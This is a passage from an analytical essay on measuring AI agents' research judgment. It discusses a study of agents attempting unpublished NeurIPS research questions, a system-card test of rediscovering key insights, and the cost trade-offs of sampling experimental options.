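Unlike TasteVal's tasks, many research projects have no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One was whether changing a language model's weights, the numbers set during training, can control its personality traits. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

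An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model credits, additional compute credits and full internet access. It then submitted a paper on each question, which the original human authors graded as they would a conference submission. On a scale of 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the detection paper a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering, and the original authors said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But the agents abandoned those ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on detection considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left before its original deadline. It never returned to them and wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal workings offered no advantage for detecting the problem. Both agents left more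 than half of their model credits unspent.

These agents had good opening ideas, but their judgment failed later, when they had to decide whether a disappointing result had ruled out an idea. A replay evaluation that tested only the next step would therefore have measured them at their best. Kirgis and colleagues reran the detection question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw most of the same failures.

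### Whether authors can grade a different route

The graders had spent months answering the same questions, so they could spot weak evidence that an ordinary reviewer might miss. They also knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, wrote that it "basically misses the point of our paper" in a side comment that he marked as one he would leave out of a real review.

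His main objections apply whichever route the agent took. The agent chose its five personality traits by hand and measured them partly by counting words typical of each trait, although it had trained the model on similar text. This could make the method look more effective than it was. AI reviewers that saw only the finished paper raised both problems. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detection paper, agreed from experience that the signals the agent tried don't work, but objected that a few failed attempts can't show that no such signal exists.

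The importance ratings are harder to be sure about. The personality question required the agent to change the model's weights and described the main alternative, adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs, as flawed. The agent concluded that changing the weights was no better once both methods had equal capacity. Africa counted this conclusion against the paper's importance, but if correct, it is a useful answer to the question. The assignment was built around the grader's bet on changing the weights, which put a contrary result at a disadvantage in the ratings.

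Authors can therefore judge fairly whether the evidence supports a claim, but they judge less reliably whether an answer unlike their own matters. A fairer test would give outside specialists several papers on the same question, some by people and some by AI, without saying which were which. The human papers should come from researchers who had the same six days, since the original authors had months. Blind review is also noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. This is a serious problem for borderline papers, but much less so for papers that score 1 or 2 out of 6.

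### Four of five insights

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a test that measures how much of an unpublished solution a model can rediscover. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights from a machine-learning task, and Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. Anthropic lists METR, Epoch AI and additional partners as outside testers, but it doesn't attribute this test to any of them.

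The testers had no direct human baseline, but based on people's attempts at a simpler version, they estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find, test and implement the four insights. Mythos Preview missed the fifth and didn't complete the full task, partly because it had very little time. The testers also saw it judge the quality of its own ideas poorly, test hypotheses too little and draw overconfident conclusions.

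Rediscovering an insight is better evidence of judgment than proposing something similar to a later paper. The task gave clear and fairly quick feedback, so the model could check whether an idea helped, and it could not have copied the answer from a published paper. But the number of insights credited still depends on the route the task's developers took. Suppose a second route works equally well and also involves five insights, two of which are the same. A model that followed it perfectly would be credited with two out of five, the same as Opus 4.6.

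Reporting how well each model's final solution performed would help identify models that had probably found another way, because their solutions would perform well despite having little resemblance to the past human work. For Mythos Preview, which didn't finish, the four insights are reasonable evidence of partial progress. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is weaker because it rests on a difference of two insights in a single task.

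### What untried options cost

These evaluations differ by a factor of several thousand in what it costs to get one new result.

| What someone ran | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One small experiment in *rTaste*, including the cost of proposing it | $3 |
| One attempt at a TasteVal task by Opus 5.5 | $282 |
| One attempt at a TasteVal task by a human expert | $9,123 |
| One research question in Kirgis and colleagues' study | Under $1,500 in model credits, plus computing and days of expert grading |
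| One unpublished idea in Wen and colleagues' check | 103 hours of expert work, or $12,300 at TasteVal's hourly rate |

Suppose a laboratory has 200 decision points with five options each, and each option either succeeds or fails. Testing every option takes 1,000 runs. An evaluator can then score any model on all 200 decisions, as long as the model chooses from the listed options. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points if the model succeeds half the time.

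The laboratory could instead pick 40 of the decision points at random and run all five options at each. That takes 200 runs and costs a fifth as much, but the margin of error grows to about 15 points.

The laboratory could instead use the 200 runs to try one randomly chosen option at each of 200 decision points. A model's choice would match the option tried about 40 times, so its score would again have a margin of about 15 points. As with Yahoo's randomly chosen articles, the matches need no weighting by the chance of selection. But this design is worse for comparing two models, because whenever they choose differently, the laboratory has a result for at most one of them. The first sample has both results at all 40 points.

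If the laboratory cares about only one model, it should run just that model's 200 choices, which brings the margin back to 7 points. Each new model may then need up to 200 more runs, so running all 1,000 options could take fewer runs in total if there are more than five models.

| Cost of one run | All 1,000 options | 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | $3,000 | $600 |
| $282 | $282,000 | $56,400 |
| 103 hours of expert work | 103,000 hours | 20,600 hours |

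There is little reason to sample at *rTaste*'s prices, but at TasteVal's, sampling would reduce the research budget needed from large to moderate. Even the sample in the last row would take one person about ten years of full-time work.

Sampling also doesn't help much when the value of a step depends on what comes after it. Five options at each of five steps give 3,125 possible paths, and 200 random runs would cover about 6% of them. TasteVal avoids this problem by letting the model continue from its own results until the budget runs out. This measures a whole series of choices but doesn't show which one made the difference.

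For some decisions, neither approach is possible. Nobody can go back and try the other four steps on the cluster where the training jobs crashed. A company choosing between two designs for its next large model may be unable to afford even one extra full-scale run, and a small pilot might not show which design works better at full size. Choosing a problem to work on for five years is even harder to test, because the result depends on who does the work and on what other groups discover in the meantime. A second team could take up the rejected problem today, but it would start with five more years of published research than the first team had.
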